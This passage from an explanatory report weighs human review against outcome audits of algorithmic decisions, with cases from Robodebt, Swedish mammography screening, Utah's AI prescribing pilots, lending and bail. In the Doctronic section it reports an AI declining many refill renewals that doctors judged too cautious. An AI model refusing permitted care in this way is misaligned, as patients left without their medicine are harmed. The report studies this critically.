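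The true rate is probably well below 90% if patients with strong evidence or a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal. Some reversals may also rest on records the insurer didn't have the first time, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable. But the 900 patients who didn't appeal didn't necessarily accept the decision. They may have been too ill to appeal, not known that they could, or paid for the care themselves. An independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of their denials to estimate how many were wrong.

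A high success rate on appeal is still a warning, because it shows that the insurer issued many denials it could not defend when challenged, and that appealing was worthwhile for most who did. The insurer may also save money on wrong denials that nobody appeals, which gives it a reason to leave the process as it is.

### Robodebt and the limits of individual relief

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why correcting one decision may not fix the system. It calculated welfare debts by "income averaging", which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income looks like A$1,000 a fortnight, even in the months when she earned nothing. She would therefore appear to have claimed benefits while working and to owe money back.

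If she could find her old payslips, an official could see the mistake and cancel the debt. But the same formula would produce false debts for other people with irregular earnings, and each of them would have to notice the mistake and prove it. An official who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, because the error was in the method.

Courts eventually found Robodebt unlawful, and the government compensated many of its victims. Zerilli and colleagues call it the clearest international example of how not to automate public functions. Individual review could have helped end the scheme sooner if a successful appeal had led officials to check everyone else whose debt came from averaging. Psyche similarly argues that review should cover a tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

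### What can an audit do for one person?

An audit helps a wronged person most when it finds a fault that the deployer can trace to particular people. Suppose an auditor finds that the lender's software has been reading missing payslips as zero income. The lender can search its records for every applicant with a missing payslip and decide those cases again. People who never complained, or never knew the lender used a model, can then get their loans. An audit of Robodebt that compared averaged income with real payslips could have identified false debts in the same way.

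If the audit finds only a statistical gap, it does much less for any one person. Of the 2,500 people in the second group whom the lender refused, 15% would have repaid, but the auditor can't tell which. If the lender approved all 2,500, most would default. A refused applicant could use the figures to support a discrimination claim, but she needs evidence about her own finances to show that she would have repaid.

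An audit would probably miss a one-off mistake like the one about Catherine Taylor. It also wouldn't have given her a chance to speak or an explanation of why she lost.

To get a human review, a loan applicant may have to work out that a model was involved, write an objection and tell a loan officer about personal matters such as a parent's illness. An audit covers her case without her having to do any of this. But unless the lender reopens its past decisions, the most she can expect from an audit is a better chance the next time she applies.

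## Can the two rules be combined, and when does each fit?

A regulator can measure the decisions people and machines make together, reserve human review for the cases where it helps most, or relax review as good results accumulate. Swedish researchers tested selective review on more than 100,000 women, and Utah began a pilot of gradually relaxed review in autumn 2026. The best combination depends largely on how many cases there are, whether anyone learns the right answer, and how much harm a mistake does before someone can correct it.

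### Proof before use

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Several required agencies to test the algorithm, but none required them to test in advance whether staff could oversee it.

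Green objects that most research shows people can't do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look safe. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, one of his examples, the state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, but if it can, it raises the worries about error and bias that led the court to insist on discretion.

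He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate they were.
2. If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency tests this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It goes ahead only if the algorithm improves people's decisions and they can oversee it.
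3. The public or an elected body reviews the evidence and can refuse permission. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, the city council already has to approve surveillance technology.
4. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The second step compares people who have the algorithm with people who don't, but not with the algorithm alone. In the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An algorithm could therefore pass Green's test even if officials made its decisions less accurate. An agency should report how well people and the algorithm each do alone and how well they do together.

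Green would also keep human decision-making as the default when the evidence for an algorithm is weak. But the existing human process may be biased too, as Amsterdam found, so an agency should test it by the same standard as the algorithm.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price propose a different remedy in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They want the law to specify the role of the person in an automated system and give that person what the role requires. They argue that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. The role might be to correct errors, explain a decision, protect the affected person's dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down.

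This partly answers Green, whose evidence is mostly about correcting errors. A loan officer who listens to a refused applicant may give her a real hearing even if officers don't improve accuracy on average. But a lender whose reviewers failed an accuracy test could then claim that they were there to protect applicants' dignity. A law should state in advance whether reviewers are there to correct errors or to listen, and a lender shouldn't be able to cite a reviewer whose role is to listen as a safeguard against a faulty model.

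### Auditing the joint result

The hypothetical lender's auditor could calculate each result twice, once from the model's recommendations and once from the final decisions. The audit would then cover the human part of a decision, as Gillis recommends for ECGI. The lender would need both sets of results to decide what to fix.

| Model's recommendations | Final decisions | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
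| Acceptable | Acceptable | Keep monitoring |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Change or limit the review |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Keep the reviewers while repairing the model |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Suspend the model and examine the review |

Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline resembles the third row, because screeners narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. The county might have dropped the tool if it had audited only the tool. If it had audited only the final decisions, it might have given screeners less time without realising how much they were correcting.

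The lender's log contains both sets of approval rates but not both sets of errors, because of selective labels. To estimate how many bad loans the officers prevent, the lender could let a random tenth of the model's 6,000 approvals through without review. If those 600 borrowers defaulted about as often as borrowers the officers had also approved, the officers would be adding little protection against bad loans. With 600 loans and a default rate of about 7%, the margin of error would be roughly two percentage points, so the test would miss a small benefit.

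### Reviewing selected cases

A lender can save time and improve accuracy by reviewing only adverse, uncertain or contested decisions. In an earlier example, officers who reviewed every application caught 30% of the errors but wrongly overrode 5% of the correct decisions, raising total errors from 1,000 to 1,150.

Suppose 450 of the 1,000 errors are among the 1,500 applications closest to the threshold. If the same officers review only those, they correct 135 errors and add about 53, so the total falls to about 918. Reviewing every file increased the total because of the other 8,500 files, where the model was usually right.

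The benefit depends on errors being concentrated near the threshold, so the lender also needs to review contested refusals and a random sample of the rest.

The largest test of selective review comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women, in about equal numbers, to this procedure or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI sent each scan to either one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The final analysis covered 105,915 women.

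The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The result does show that AI-supported screening was "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set.

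Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers than standard reading, which detected 73.8%. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, the same as standard reading, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

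This is strong evidence that a second reviewer for every case can be unnecessary, but weaker evidence for removing the only reviewer, because a radiologist still read every scan. The AI also both sorted the scans and helped radiologists read them, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

The researchers could also learn about cancers in women whom radiologists had cleared, but a lender has no such follow-up on the people it refuses.

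### Relaxing review as evidence accumulates

In Utah, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that doctors' reviews become lighter in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of them:

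1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a person.

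ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly check of a sample, but the state also describes the check as monthly. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state.

The state can also tighten review again. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription. The AI can't treat minors, pregnant patients or people with severe acne, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time. The pilot therefore combines relaxed review with selective review.

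The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. If doctors would agree with 92% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have nearly a one in five chance of reaching 95% agreement in a sample of 100. And if none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. That uncertainty may be tolerable for mild acne treatments, but it wouldn't be for a drug that could kill someone.

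A high agreement rate also doesn't prove that the AI is accurate, because doctors who see its prescription before deciding may defer to it. That would raise the agreement rate and lead to lighter review. The state could guard against this by using seeded cases or by having some doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. The state already has independent auditors examine the AI's decision logs and test its safeguards.

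Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how much the agreement rate can depend on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When a doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor saw only the disagreements, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send the second doctor a sample of renewals that the first had approved.

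The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Slides from the State of Utah describe overcaution as good, and it may be safer than careless renewal, but a patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a doctor can also be harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly requires separate agreement rates for approvals and denials.

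The state has since made it harder for Doctronic to move to lighter review. The company originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 240 birth control renewals could have helped qualify a psychiatric drug that the AI had renewed only ten times.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended. The American College of Physicians objected to renewing prescriptions without a doctor's review because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A high agreement rate doesn't resolve that objection if the reviewing doctors see only the information the AI collected.

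A lender that followed Utah's approach could measure little in the first few months except how often its model agreed with its loan officers, because loans can take years to go bad. If the officers were too strict with one group, a model that reproduced their decisions would still qualify for lighter review. The lender should therefore wait for repayment results and independently recheck a sample of refusals before relaxing review.

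### What each rule costs

The earlier examples were based on 10 minutes per application. A more careful review that includes some phone calls might average 15 minutes. For 10,000 applications a year, that is 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The staff time needed for review rises in proportion to the number of cases.

Much of an audit's cost is fixed, because someone has to collect the data and write and check the analysis, whether there are 500 cases or 100,000. The table assumes that an audit costs the equivalent of 500 hours of staff time, which is an invented figure.

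| Applications a year | Review of every case | Audit | Audit time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 hours | 500 hours | 60 minutes |
| 2,000 | 500 hours | 500 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2,500 hours | 500 hours | 3 minutes |
| 100,000 | 25,000 hours | 500 hours | 18 seconds |

The smallest lender pays more per application for an outcome audit than larger lenders do, and learns less from it. If its 500 applicants come equally from two groups, it has 250 in each, slightly fewer than the 270 per group needed to reliably detect a gap between approval rates of 60% and 48%. It would do better to spend 125 hours on careful human review.

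The lender with 10,000 applications can follow both rules if it reviews only some of them. Reviewing 1,500 uncertain cases, 200 contested refusals and a random sample of 300 others would take 500 hours. Adding the audit brings the total to 1,000 hours, less than half the time needed to review every application. These figures don't include the harm wrong decisions do to applicants, which could justify spending more time.

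Exempting small deployers from audits could leave a widely used tool untested. A landlord who receives 40 applications a year can review them all in ten hours, but 40 are too few for statistics to show much. But if 500 such landlords use the same screening software, it screens 20,000 applications a year. It would then make sense for the vendor to pay for an audit, and each landlord would only have to report the final decisions. One landlord's discrimination might still not show up in the pooled results, so applicants would also need a way to complain about individual decisions.

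In a small organisation, the only person available to review a decision may be the one who made it. Several small organisations could share an outside reviewer for contested cases.

### Which features favour which rule?

Green would leave a decision to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and mostly to the algorithm in the opposite case. For decisions in between, he would use the algorithm only if research showed that it improved human decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy puts more weight on harm, and is less willing to test AI where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

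A regulator also has to consider whether anyone can check the results. Audits are better suited to systems that make many decisions and affect large groups, because the cost is spread across more decisions and gaps between groups are easier to detect. They work best when it soon becomes clear whether each decision was right, because the deployer can then find and correct errors before they harm many more people.

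Review before a decision takes effect is most valuable when the harm is hard to reverse and the reviewer can obtain information that the model lacks. The table applies these criteria to four decisions.

| | Loan | Benefit cut | Job application | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Often thousands a year | Often thousands a year | From dozens to thousands per job | Thousands a year in a large city |
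| When the truth is known | After months or years, for approved borrowers | Often within days, if someone checks the records | Rarely, and only for people hired | Within months, for released defendants |
| Can a correction undo the harm? | Often, with a later loan | Partly, with back payments | Rarely, once someone else has the job | No, after time in jail or a violent crime |
| What the model may lack | Why income fell | When the person actually earned the money | The quality of someone's work | Circumstances described at a hearing |
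| Size of groups | Usually large | Usually large | Often small | Large for a city, small for one judge |

#### A loan

Audits suit a large lender because it has many cases and its refusals rarely do immediate, permanent harm. The lender should also have officers review uncertain and contested refusals, because they can ask for missing facts. An applicant who would lose a house purchase because of a delay needs a faster review than one who wants a new credit card. A small lender should rely more on review and on audits of its vendor's model across many lenders.

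#### A benefit cut

Someone who loses a benefit may miss a rent payment long before an appeal succeeds, so an official should review the case and contact the claimant before the cut takes effect. As in the Robodebt cases, payslips can show whether the claimant was earning money at the time, so the official, unlike a loan officer, often doesn't have to predict anything.

Because the agency can find out whether a proposed cut is correct, it can also audit for errors cheaply. A second official could check a random sample of 200 proposed cuts against original records. If 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The agency should then stop similar cuts while it looks for the cause, even if few claimants have complained.

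#### A job application

The right combination depends on how many people apply. In the Colorado example, software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. A recruiter could read the other 77 applications in about six and a half hours, at five minutes each, whereas an audit of 87 people would detect only a very large gap in outcomes.

An employer with 10,000 applicants has enough data for an audit, but reading every application would take more than 800 hours. Its recruiters could instead read the applications near the cutoff and a random sample of the other rejections. Smaller employers need an audit that combines results from many users of the same tool. For employers of any size, review on request may come too late to help the applicant. Colorado gives employers 45 days to complete a review, and someone else may have started the job by then. Applicants would benefit more from a review before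 the employer makes an offer.

#### A bail decision

Neither time in jail nor a violent crime by a released defendant can be undone, so a judge should decide before a defendant is detained. But in the study by Angelova and colleagues, overrides usually made release decisions less accurate, so a court should give judges more information and audit the combined results, including overrides by race. The city in that study had enough cases for such an audit, but judges averaged only about 610 cases each over three and a half years, so an audit could show much less about each judge.

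The court could also use hearing time more selectively. The study's override rates imply that the algorithm recommended detention in about one case in seven. For every 100 cases, the court could spend 20 minutes on each of those 14 or so and two and a half minutes on each of the others, which would take about as long as 100 five-minute hearings. A judge who wanted to detain someone the algorithm recommended releasing would have to hold the longer hearing first, which would give the defence time to present facts the algorithm didn't have.
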